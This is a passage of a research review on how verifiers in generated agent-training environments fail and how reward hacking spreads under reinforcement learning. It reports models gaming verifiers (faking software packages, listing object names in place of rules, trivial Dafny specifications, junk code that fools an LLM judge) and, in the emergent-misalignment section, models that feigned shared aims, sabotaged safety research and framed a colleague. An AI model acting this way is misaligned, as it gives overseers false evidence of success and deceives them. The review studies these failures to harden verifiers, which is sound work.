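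A language model can also search for flaws by trying to earn the reward without doing the task. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models attacked 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the verifiers' code. They found ways to cheat on 22 per cent of the tasks, according to a model judge whose decisions people audited. On one task, a model could cheat by faking a software package, a running process or a program file. Blocking one of these methods would leave the others open, so the search has to be repeated after every repair.

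Running an exploit gives stronger evidence than asking a model whether it works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified by comparing how each suspicious patch and the reference patch behave. It cites a study in which a model judge identified malicious patches with only 55.4 per cent accuracy.

### Checks for unintended changes

A solver can do everything the user asked for and also cause side effects that nobody wanted. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether the human-written verifiers in these two benchmarks detect such side effects. Abrich took correct solutions, added an unrequested change, checked that the change appeared in the saved data, and then ran the official verifier.

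One AppWorld task is to request money from colleagues who haven't paid for their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Repeating the last one creates a fourth, but the verifier accepts the result because it matches requests to people without counting the requests. Of the 16 kinds of AppWorld task in the audit, repeating the last action changed the data again in five, and the verifiers missed the repetition in two of those.

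Adding one condition on the number of new records closed both gaps. The revised verifiers rejected all six faulty runs and accepted all six correct ones. They also accepted 13 earlier language-model runs that the original verifiers had passed.

In WorkArena, which simulates office work in a browser, Abrich filled in a form field that the task didn't mention. The verifier accepted all 36 runs with a valid comparison. WorkArena checks for such changes, but it stores the warning in the web page, and submitting the form usually erases it. Checking after every step caught some of these changes, but not those in text fields filled in last.

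Both benchmarks handled missing or incorrect work much better. AppWorld's verifiers rejected all 168 such runs. Abrich designed the changes after reading the verifiers' code, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how common they are.

If the task is to order a red mug from a generated shop, a verifier could require exactly one new order and forbid changes to tables that the oracle solution did not change. This would reject a run that ordered a second mug or deleted an address, but accept one that ordered a different red mug from the oracle's. AutoForge's exact comparison of databases would reject the different mug.

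### Independent solvers, model judges and human inspection

Having someone else solve the task can also reveal overly strict verifiers. *DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark about getting research software to run, built a reference installation for each of 51 tasks independently of the verifiers, and all 51 passed. EnvFactory (Xu et al.) generates several solutions to each task and selects the best as the reference. It also marks arguments whose values don't matter, such as a limit on the number of search results, so that the reward doesn't depend on them.

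Independent attempts can also show that the environment is broken. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6 per cent of the tasks in newly generated web environments had a working solution within the step limit. Three rounds of checking and repair raised this to 90.7 per cent. Fixed rules caught simple structural errors, but both they and a single review by a language model missed many faults that blocked a task halfway through.

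A language model can also judge each attempt alongside the code check. In Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues describe a solver that tried to create a routine, but an imperfection in the environment left the database unchanged. A code check that required a change would have reported a failure, but the judge could tell from the transcript that the solver had succeeded. Using a judge in this way reduces false negatives, but the judge can also pass an attempt that really failed.

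*AgentSynth* (2025) tested its model judge on slightly altered results of computer tasks. The judge wrongly accepted 12 per cent of near-misses and correctly accepted 94 per cent of harmless variants. Unintended changes seem harder to judge. Abrich cites an experiment in which GPT-5.5 identified only 24.1 per cent of 232 harmful side effects. Counting new orders is a simpler and more reliable way to detect such effects.

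Reviewers can inspect a random sample of the finished tasks, but finding no faults in a small sample doesn't show that faults are rare. If a share f of tasks is faulty, the chance that n random tasks include no faulty one is (1 − f)^n, which is 5 per cent when f is about 3/n. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 300 tasks can be reasonably confident only that the share is below about 1 per cent. In a collection the size of SynthAPI's, 1 per cent would be about 4,600 tasks. The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every fault.

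### Flaws in tests that people wrote

Human-written tests contain many errors too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent.

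In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one problem described a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

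The sample isn't representative of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions cause such failures, so they are bound to be more common in the sample. The 59.4 per cent corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the full 500, and the 362 problems outside the sample may add to that number. The sample is particularly unsuitable for finding tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those.

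OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* started with all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer programming tasks. An automated filter flagged 286. Research agents, with a person making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. Engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's estimate of about 30 per cent therefore applies to the whole public set, though nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks as closely.

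The best models passed 80.3 per cent of SWE-bench Pro, more than the share of tasks without known flaws, so they must have passed some broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task when the tests are too lenient, when it guesses an unstated requirement, or when it has seen the solution in training. The engineers found lenient tests to be the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review.

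The audits don't show that generated verifiers are as good as those that people write specifically as verifiers. Programmers on ordinary software projects wrote SWE-bench's tests, each to check one change. VerifierBench can't settle the question either, because it treats the human-written verifiers as correct once they have passed an audit.

That audit provides some evidence about verifiers written for benchmarks. Yin and colleagues ran each verifier on correct and incorrect attempts, repeated the runs, and removed individual checks to see whether any verdict changed. They excluded 45 of 267 tasks because of confirmed defects. These were all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and 8 of the 230 from other benchmarks. In 35 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the same piece of code wrongly counted skipped tests as passed, so one correction would fix all 35.

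## What training does with a verifier that can be fooled

Some flawed verifiers will pass every check and be used in training. Suppose one of them is the mug verifier that ignores colour, and the solver makes eight attempts. Three order a red mug, one orders a blue mug, and four end without an order. GRPO gives all four orders the same weight, +1, so training makes blue orders more likely along with red ones. We can't tell from a single group whether blue orders will eventually replace red ones.

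### When an accepted error spreads

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide the solver's attempts into correct ones, rejected ones and false positives, which they call hacks. Let G and H be the probabilities of a correct attempt and a hack, p = G + H the pass rate, and q = H/p the share of accepted attempts that are hacks. If the verifier never rejects a correct attempt and training proceeds in infinitely small steps, then

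rate of change of ln(H/G) = p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − n) + q·|h − g|²].

The terms h, g and n are the average parameter changes that would make hacks, correct attempts and rejected attempts more probable, respectively, and the dot product measures how much two changes point in the same direction. Hacks become more probable relative to correct attempts when the bracketed expression is positive.

The term with q is never negative, and it increases as hacks make up more of the accepted attempts. The other term can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours correct attempts over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct attempts. For example, a solver may fail the mug task mostly because it runs out of turns comparing products. Training then favours ordering sooner, which can also make the solver more likely to order the first mug it finds, whatever its colour.

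In the simplest case, the solver chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. The bracket then equals 2q − 1, so hacks' share of the accepted attempts grows only if it is already more than half. In the group of eight above, their share is a quarter, so training would favor red orders. A rare false positive therefore doesn't have to spread. But if the solver never orders a red mug, hacks are the only accepted attempts and get all the reward.

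Answers in a real network share parameters, which can help hacks. In simple simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose with reward when hacks started at 10 per cent of accepted attempts. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout.

The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt contains a hint in which those two digits are right and the earlier ones are wrong. If the correct result is 482736, the hint might be 190536, and a solver that copies it earns full reward. The researchers first trained the model on examples, of which 30 per cent were correct, 30 per cent were hacks and 40 per cent were rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test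 prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The researchers planted both the flaw and the hint, so this result shows how far a hack can spread, but not how often this happens in practice.

A developer can't tell from the training record alone whether a model is fooling the verifier. Suppose one user wants any mug and another wants a red one, and the same verifier scores both tasks. The attempts, rewards and parameter changes can be identical for both tasks, even though a blue mug is correct only for the first user. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of such a record is guaranteed to find hacks, or to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. Such a guarantee requires outside information, such as a person's interpretation of what the user wanted.

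Their remedy relies on audits, which show whether an accepted answer is correct. The method calculates the parameter change that would make the audited hacks less likely, then removes the part of that change that would interfere with the growth of the pass rate. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2 per cent when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they audited a random quarter of them.

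A program can audit the digit task because it has the right answers. For generated tasks, a person or a better verifier would have to do the auditing. *Agent World Model* uses 1,024 attempts per training step. If half of them were accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted attempts would mean 128 audits per step.

### A leaky test suite with little effect

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested how naturally occurring verifier flaws affect training. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three human-written tests per problem. An extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 problems, with either the original tests or only the added ones as the verifier, and did five runs of 400 steps with each. Zhang fixed the main comparison in advance, including how large a difference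 would count as harmful.

On 292 other problems, the model trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained without them. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set. Both versions improved on the untrained model. Results for two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, were also within the limit.

The original tests did accept many wrong programs. Around 15 per cent of the attempts they rewarded failed the extra tests, and this share barely changed during training. A review of all 2,821 such attempts found real errors in 48 per cent. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as a time limit or a faulty extra test. So roughly 7 per cent of the rewarded attempts were incorrect, and the comparison was between two imperfect test suites.

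In 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one accepted attempt, depending on the model, every accepted attempt failed the extra tests, so only wrong programs were rewarded. False positives still did not become more common. Zhang found that the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang also found that the wrong programs had little in common, so training had no single trick to reinforce. On the problem with the largest persistent group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different.

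Runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Meta models showed no growth either, although a four-point rise would probably have gone undetected in the Meta runs. An exploratory analysis was limited to held-out problems with weak original tests. On these problems, the Qwen model did 1.6 points worse after training with the original tests, but the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better, so there is no consistent sign of hidden damage.

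This is good evidence that ordinary gaps in tests can be nearly harmless for small models on short problems. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, where a stronger solver has more opportunities to find a shortcut.

Zhang also found that developers can predict which problems will produce false positives. The untrained model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Across problems, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false positives in training. Eighteen of the 250 problems accounted for about half of those false positives.

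### One loophole in every task

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), every task had the same loophole. The solver sees descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and must find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier, a single program designed by people, checks only whether the rule correctly labels the trains in the task. A solver can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. Some models produced lists that looked like rules about individual cars.

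To expose such answers, the researchers rename every train and car and test each answer again. The red-car rule still works because the colours haven't changed, but a list of the old names fails.

| Model | Answers that failed only after renaming, in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
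| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| Olmo-3 32B and 7B | 0 |
| Eight models without this kind of training | 0 |

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their comparison is weaker than it looks, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models took no shortcuts despite the same kind of training. The models took 458 shortcuts in the harder half of the levels and 40 in the easier half. This fits the mathematical argument, since hacks compete with fewer correct answers when tasks are hard.

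Helff and colleagues got more direct evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that renames the objects first. For the copy trained with the original verifier, the rewards under the two verifiers began to diverge around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. For the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. Each copy was trained only once, but the difference was large, and the cause is clear because only the verifier differed.

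### Specifications that a model wrote

Language models helped write the verifiers in Tan (2026), *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT. The tasks are in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that proves whether a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. The tool is much stricter than a set of tests, but it proves only what the specification requires. In Tan's first experiment, the specifications came from a model that had translated ordinary programming problems.

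A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these tasks improved quickly. Its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1, with partial credit for programs that compiled but couldn't be proved correct. Tan then read the answers to the five problems the system had logged. One problem was to find a packing arrangement, but its specification required only that the result be at least zero. The model's program returned 0, and Dafny proved it correct.

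In another problem, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that calculates the answer, and the model called it. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, but the program does return the right area, so this case is better described as a leaked solution than as a false positive.

Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the specifications in a larger collection and kept those that matched the original problem, revealed little of the solution and weren't too easy. This filter passed 196 of the 677 tasks from the first source, or 29 per cent, compared with 66 per cent of the 443 tasks from DafnyBench, an existing collection of verified programs. The difference suggests that the translated specifications were worse, although it also reflects how easy the tasks were.

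During training on the filtered tasks, the average held-out reward rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Tan had also changed the answer format and the mix of tasks, so we can't tell how much of the earlier score came from loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter model that could see Dafny's error messages and try up to four times did better, with its success rate on held-out tasks rising from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent.

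Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training on fully generated tasks, but it also has the weakest evidence of hacking. Five logged problems show that a solver will exploit a weak specification, but they don't show how much of the improvement depended on doing so.

### An answer that overwhelmed the judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Meta of simulated smartphone tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. People wrote the tasks and the reference actions. A program compares the solver's actions with the reference actions and requires exact matches for details such as the recipient of an email. For free text, a language model judges whether the solver's message is equivalent to the reference.

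When the researchers used an early version of this verifier for reinforcement learning, the solver learned to fool the judge in search tasks. The only action to check in these tasks is the final answer, so verification depended almost entirely on the judge's assessment of a text. The solver filled its answers with increasingly complicated code that contained no useful information, and the judge accepted them. The researchers report that adding a check of the answer's style that doesn't depend on the task stopped this behaviour, but they don't say how often it had occurred.

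They then tested the verifier by altering reference actions in ways that should or shouldn't change its verdict, and by comparing its verdicts with human labels for 450 attempts by various models.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Accepted attempts that were correct | Correct attempts that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Program and language model | 98% | 99% | 95% |

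When the language model judged alone, nearly half of the attempts it accepted were failures. The combined verifier made very few such mistakes, but the 450 attempts came from models that were taking the benchmark, not being trained against the verifier. Training rewards a solver for whatever the verifier accepts, so the solver can learn to exploit errors that are rare in such a sample. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that their altered actions also catch only the behaviours they anticipated.

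### Misbehaviour beyond the training tasks

Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to the flawed tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models trained in coding environments with exploitable verifiers. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack also pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. The most reliable countermeasure was inoculation prompting, where the training instructions present reward hacking as acceptable. Models trained this way still learned to hack, but the misbehaviour didn't spread to other situations.

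Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to pass without solving the problem. They ran the training five times. The models that learned to hack eventually hacked in nearly every attempt, and they also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios. In one scenario, a model could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack. Repairing the environment also reduced misbehaviour.

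The researchers then tried to inoculate a model with about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed approval of hacking afterwards, but training on the flawed tasks made it misbehave more than models that had not been given the documents. Overall misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across the four runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

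Researchers also disagree about inoculation prompts. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common countermeasures can hide misbehaviour so that it appears only when the context contains particular cues. If so, a model could pass a test because the test didn't contain those cues.

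It is uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary false positives. A solver that orders a blue mug by mistake has no reason to treat the mistake as cheating, and Zhang notes that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment read like honest attempts. But Jose and Stastny's tasks were impossible to solve honestly, and the instructions pointed to the alternatives. A bug in a generated environment can also make a task impossible to solve honestly.

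### Whether more tasks dilute the flaws

Generating a hundred times as many tasks could plausibly make the solver either more or less likely to learn to exploit flawed verifiers. If 5 per cent of verifiers are flawed, 1,000 tasks include 50 flawed ones and 100,000 include 5,000, which gives the solver many more opportunities to learn a hack. But each flawed task is then a much smaller part of the training, so a trick that works in only one of them may never matter.

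The more flawed tasks there are, the more likely the solver is to discover a hack. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one in each flawed task, its chance of finding at least one is about 5 per cent with 50 such tasks and over 99 per cent with 5,000. But the discovery matters little unless the hack also works on other tasks.

Suppose a flaw lets a trick earn reward in a share f of tasks, and honest work succeeds in a share s. A solver that can't identify the flawed tasks gets an average reward of f if it always uses the trick and s if it always works honestly. If f is 5 per cent, honest work earns more when s is 50 per cent, but the trick earns more when s is 3 per cent, which is close to the lowest pass rate that some developers accept. A solver that can identify the flawed tasks can use the trick there and work honestly elsewhere, for an average reward of f + (1 − f)s, which is at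 least as high as s. None of these values depends on the total number of tasks, so generating more tasks dilutes a flaw only if the new tasks don't repeat it.

The experiments are consistent with this.

| Experiment | Who wrote the verifier | Did many tasks share the flaw? | Did hacks become more common? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moya and colleagues, digits | researchers, with a planted flaw | yes | yes |
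| Zhang, MBPP | people | no, the errors varied | no |
| Helff and colleagues, trains | people | yes | yes |
| Tan, Dafny | a language model wrote the specifications | some kinds of flaw recurred | apparently, in the few logged answers |
| Froger and colleagues, smartphone | people, with a language model as judge | yes, in search tasks | yes, but with no published rate |
| Jose and Stastny, coding | existing problems with deliberately wrong tests | yes | yes, to nearly 100% |

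Hacks became clearly more common only in experiments where many tasks shared a loophole. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the experiments also differed in model size, task length and whether the prompt pointed to the hack. Zhang cites an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues that varied the verifier's errors more directly. In that experiment, systematic false positives could make training collapse, and the damage depended on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate.

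A hack can also carry over to tasks with different verifiers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models trained in its environment, once they had learned to hack there, also hacked on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and less often on harder LeetCode problems. Dilution is therefore weaker than you would expect from counting identical flaws. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies sharing across prompts in small, controlled experiments, some of which spread the same total probability of a hack over more accepted answers. It finds that this sharing can suppress or amplify reward hacking.

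Verifiers generated by one model are likely to share flaws, because a model tends to repeat its omissions. If its verifier for a mug shop doesn't check the number of orders, its verifiers for a bookshop and a pharmacy probably won't either. A solver that places every order twice would then earn full reward in all three shops, even though the tasks look varied.

An experiment could distinguish between the two predictions by varying the number of tasks and whether their verifiers share a flaw. In one collection, 5 per cent of the verifiers would have the same flaw, and in another, 5 per cent would each have a different flaw. A developer would train identical solvers on 1,000 and 100,000 tasks from each collection, with the same total number of attempts, and score every attempt with a stricter verifier whose scores are not used in training. If variety protects the solver, hacks should spread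 in the first collection at both sizes and stay rare in the second. If hacks also spread in the second, and do so faster with 100,000 tasks, the number of flaws itself matters.

None of the training experiments in the table varied the number of tasks in this way. A real generator's flaws would fall between those of the two collections, so a developer would need to know how many distinct mistakes the generator's verifiers contain. Zhang's method could provide a first estimate. The untrained solver would attempt a sample of the tasks, a stricter verifier would identify the wrong solutions that the original verifier accepted, and a person would sort them by cause.

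## What generated tasks leave out

Even if every verifier in a generated mug shop were correct, a solver trained there could be unprepared for a real mug shop. It might never have handled a gift card, a customer who changes her mind, or two records that give different addresses for the same person.

A generator can leave out whole kinds of work because they aren't in its prompt or its list of categories. It can include the right kind of work but omit the local rules and exceptions. The software and users it simulates can be more orderly than real ones. It also tends to leave out tasks whose results a simple program can't check.

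### Work that isn't on the list

SynthAPI's eight categories are shopping, music, productivity, finance, fitness, messaging, utilities and social apps. Gemini could probably write an app for a hospital ward or a law firm, but the process includes no instruction to do so.

The prompts narrow the range further. An instruction should be one or two sentences long, roughly 15 to 40 words, and its difficulty should come from a single constraint rather than many steps. It should sound like casual speech, but it must name the app and leave no doubt about the goal. This excludes vague requests that a customer might well make, such as "Can you sort out my order from last week?" Every task also stays within one app, so a solver never has to look up a friend's address in one app and use another to send a mug there.

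Anyone can find these restrictions by reading the prompts, but it is harder to notice what Gemini omits when it lists the things a person can do in an app. SynthAPI draws its tasks from that list, so if the list leaves out gift cards, for example, no later step is likely to add them. This differs from diversity collapse, in which a proposer's range shrinks during training, because the omitted tasks are missing from the start.

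Leaving out a kind of task does little harm if the solver can do it anyway. Szot and colleagues tested this with four sets of tasks that the models hadn't trained on. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, before training and after training on the full dataset.

| Test | 4-billion model | 9-billion model | 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SynthAPI apps | 0.3 → 53.0 | 1.5 → 64.0 | 20.0 → 69.8 |
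| AppWorld, harder part | 14.7 → 66.4 | 26.4 → 77.0 | 61.5 → 81.5 |
| BFCLv3, multi-turn | 27.3 → 51.1 | 39.3 → 53.6 | 54.4 → 65.0 |
| ASTRA-Bench, hardest tasks | 57.4 → 74.2 | 71.8 → 76.8 | 80.2 → 82.3 |

AppWorld's tasks often combine information from several apps, so practice in single apps carried over to work across apps. Familiarity with the interface may explain some of the gain, since the models had the same lookup functions in the benchmarks as in training, but it is unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points.

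The gains were smallest on ASTRA-Bench, where each task comes with extensive information about an invented user's life. The largest model gained only 2.1 points there, and training it on either of two smaller SynthAPI datasets left it slightly below its score before training. The model had less room to improve, but the result is also consistent with generated apps offering little practice with rich personal data.

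The tests don't measure how well a model handles conversations. SynthAPI has no simulated user, so Szot and colleagues chose benchmarks in which dealing with a user isn't the main difficulty. They acknowledge that real assistants have to ask users for missing details.

Their comparisons at equal budget also set one generated dataset against another, so they can't show what the same number of real tasks would have added. *Explorer-Zero* comes closer by comparing self-play with human-written tasks in AppWorld. The human-written tasks did slightly better than self-play and still helped after it, so they may have contained something the generated ones lacked. But the solver practised in the same apps it was tested in, so the experiment measures only what was missing from the tasks, not from the software.

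### Rules and habits the generator doesn't know

Suppose a real mug shop accepts returns within 30 days, but its staff have always made an exception for a hotel that orders 200 mugs at a time. A language model writing a task about a mug shop will probably include the 30-day rule, because many shops have one, but it has no information about the exception for the hotel.

The model generating the tasks could invent an exception different from the shop's real one, and that might be nearly as useful. A solver trained on many invented exceptions may learn to read the returns policy and check a customer's history before it refuses anything. It can then find the shop's real exception if someone has written it down. If only the staff know the exception, training on invented ones can't help much unless the solver has also learned when to ask them.

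Long documents are a related weakness. Szot and colleagues say that SynthAPI's content lacks the depth of long email chains and notes because a model invents all of it. In a real email chain, a March message may matter only because someone contradicted it in June, and a model that writes 50 emails has to plan such connections. SynthAPI also cuts off each step's output after 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words), so a solver would have to read a long document in pieces.

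*Agent-World*, the ByteDance project that uses existing models to build training data for a new one, looks for the missing detail on the web. Its themes come from a public directory of tool servers, from tool documentation, and from product requirement documents, in which companies describe what software for a particular industry has to do. An agent searches for data on each theme, builds a database from it, and expands the database over several rounds. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. As with other tasks drawn from real material, the environments contain facts that a model would not have invented, but a detail such as a shop's arrangement with a hotel is unlikely to be on the web.

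Some companies expect to make money by supplying such private knowledge. In *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, Constantin (2026) reports that micro1 plans to spend $1bn within 12 months on data from other companies, and quotes the phrase "exceptions that require judgment". The plan is evidence that micro1 thinks it can sell this data, but not that the data will make agents better.

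Imitations of existing websites have the same problem. The laboratory researcher who complained to Barber and Denain about buggy clones still said there were good reasons to use them. Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for an ordinary website replica, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack.

Agents can find and repair many of a clone's bugs, as they did in Echoverse, but a clone that runs without errors can still lack edge cases that the real product handles. Barber and Denain point out that a company such as Salesforce or Slack understands the edge cases of its own product better than anyone else. They mention partnerships between AI laboratories and product companies, including OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe, and think it likely that the product companies often help create environments or tasks.

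People also supply the contents of invented workplaces. The American radio station WOWO, summarising a report in *The Atlantic*, describes Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer that exists only as a training environment. The technology company Turing gave it financial records, performance reviews, internal emails, disputes and office gossip. For other environments, companies hire former lawyers, bankers and consultants to recreate cases from their professions. One is a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 fictional documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate. A language model could write each of these documents, but the lawyer knows which ones such a case would contain and where they would be inconsistent.

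Human-written scenarios have their own bias. The employees of Cirrus Sleep often burn out and rarely take time off, although the company promotes rest. The report raises the concern that AI systems could pick up such norms.

Another approach is to start from real cases. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* describes a benchmark of 88 problems about checking a company before buying it. The data come from real private transactions, with identifying details removed, and finance professionals wrote and reviewed every problem. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but it suggests that the vendor still considers it worth paying people to write and review problems.

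### Failing tools and unclear requests

SynthAPI's software is deterministic, so the same actions on the same data always give the same result. Real systems regularly give different results, as when a search for mugs times out and then works a minute later. The prompt for SynthAPI's starting data also requires consistent references between records, so an order shouldn't point to a customer who doesn't exist, but real systems regularly contain such errors.

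Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, tested whether a generator can add this kind of mess. They started with environments built by ScaleEnv's method and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, disturb them in two ways:

- The simulated user becomes vague, changes or contradicts earlier wishes, or adds irrelevant information.
- A tool returns an error, an incomplete answer, false information or unnecessary detail.

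The goal of the task stays the same, which is meant to keep the task solvable and the reward meaningful. For example, a customer might first ask for "something for coffee" and only later make clear that she wants a red mug, but the solver still has to order the red mug.

The solver makes 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them with disturbances. The method computes weights separately for the attempts with disturbances (noisy) and those without (clean). If 24 of 32 clean attempts succeed but only 8 of 32 noisy ones do, weighting all 64 together would give every success +1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, a noisy success gets +1.73 and a noisy failure only −0.58. The solver is therefore rewarded more for succeeding despite a broken tool and penalized less for failing with one.

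Training begins without noise. When the success rate with a given kind of noise comes within five percentage points of the rate without it, the system makes that noise more frequent and more severe. But a solver that fails almost every task also has nearly equal success rates with and without noise, so it wrongly counts as robust under this rule.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with GSPO, the variant of GRPO it builds on. They tested both on customer service in retail, airlines and telecom, and on food delivery, in-store services and travel. The scores below are simple averages over these six areas.

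| Training | 8-billion model, clean test | 8-billion model, noisy test | 32-billion model, clean test | 32-billion model, noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| Without noise | 28.6 | 22.1 | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| With noise | 29.9 | 25.9 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Noise lowered the untrained models' scores by about a quarter. Training without noise raised the scores, but noise still lowered them by nearly the same proportion. After training with noise, the drop was only about a seventh, and scores on the clean tests also rose slightly.

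The proportion of noisy attempts in training mattered. When the researchers added noise to every attempt instead of mixing clean and noisy ones, the smaller model scored 13.3 on noisy food-delivery tasks, compared with 16.0 after training without noise and 21.5 with the full method. Keeping the noise at a constant level instead of raising it gradually lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

The experiment shows that a generator can fill a gap that someone has already identified, but it is less informative about other disturbances. The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench, which shares eight authors with the training study and, like that study, divides noise into disturbances by users and by tools. A stricter test would leave one kind of noise, such as false information from tools, out of training and measure whether practice with the other kinds helps with it. Chen and colleagues say that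 they chose common kinds of noise without trying to cover every kind, and that real noise can be more complex.

Errors in real data also tend to have causes. If a shop's stock count is wrong every Monday because nobody enters the weekend's returns until noon, a good employee learns to wait or to check the shelf. A solver trained on random errors will probably learn to repeat the search, which in this shop would return the same wrong number each time.

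### Goals that a program can't check

A verifier can confirm that the shop sent an apology to a customer whose mug arrived broken, but it can't easily check whether the apology would satisfy her. A generator that needs a program to check every result will therefore either leave out such tasks or reduce them to the part a program can check, which here is that an email exists. The verifier is then correct for the task as written, but the task no longer tests whether the apology is any good.

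The same thing happens in programming, where tests are plentiful. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a task's tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Giving them all the same reward doesn't train a solver to produce the better ones.

Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes an attempt to generate tasks without this restriction. The company argues that unit tests can't check most professional work, such as acquisition memos and lawsuit timelines. It generates open-ended tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, and designs a reward for each one. Reinforcement learning on these tasks improved the open model GLM-5.3 Flash on all six office-work benchmarks the company tried, by 4.1 points on average. The gain is modest and reported by the company itself, but it suggests that models can generate useful tasks with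 goals that unit tests can't check.

Filling this gap brings back the problem of unreliable verdicts, because someone or something has to judge the memo. If the judge is a language model, a solver can learn to produce answers it scores highly regardless of quality, as when the solver in Froger and colleagues' experiment got meaningless code past its judge. Halluminate combines several kinds of verifier. For example, a program could check whether the debt in a memo matches the accounts, so that a judge assesses only the argument. This limits the damage a bad judge can do, but the argument may be what the client is paying for.

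### Which gaps leave a trace

Perhaps a language model, like a person, can notice that a shop has no gift cards. *Agent-World* makes this part of training. The system writes new tasks in its environments to test the solver, looks for areas where the solver is weak, and generates more tasks and environments for those areas. The solver then trains on them, and the cycle repeats. *Agent-World* reports that performance on outside benchmarks rose with the number of rounds.

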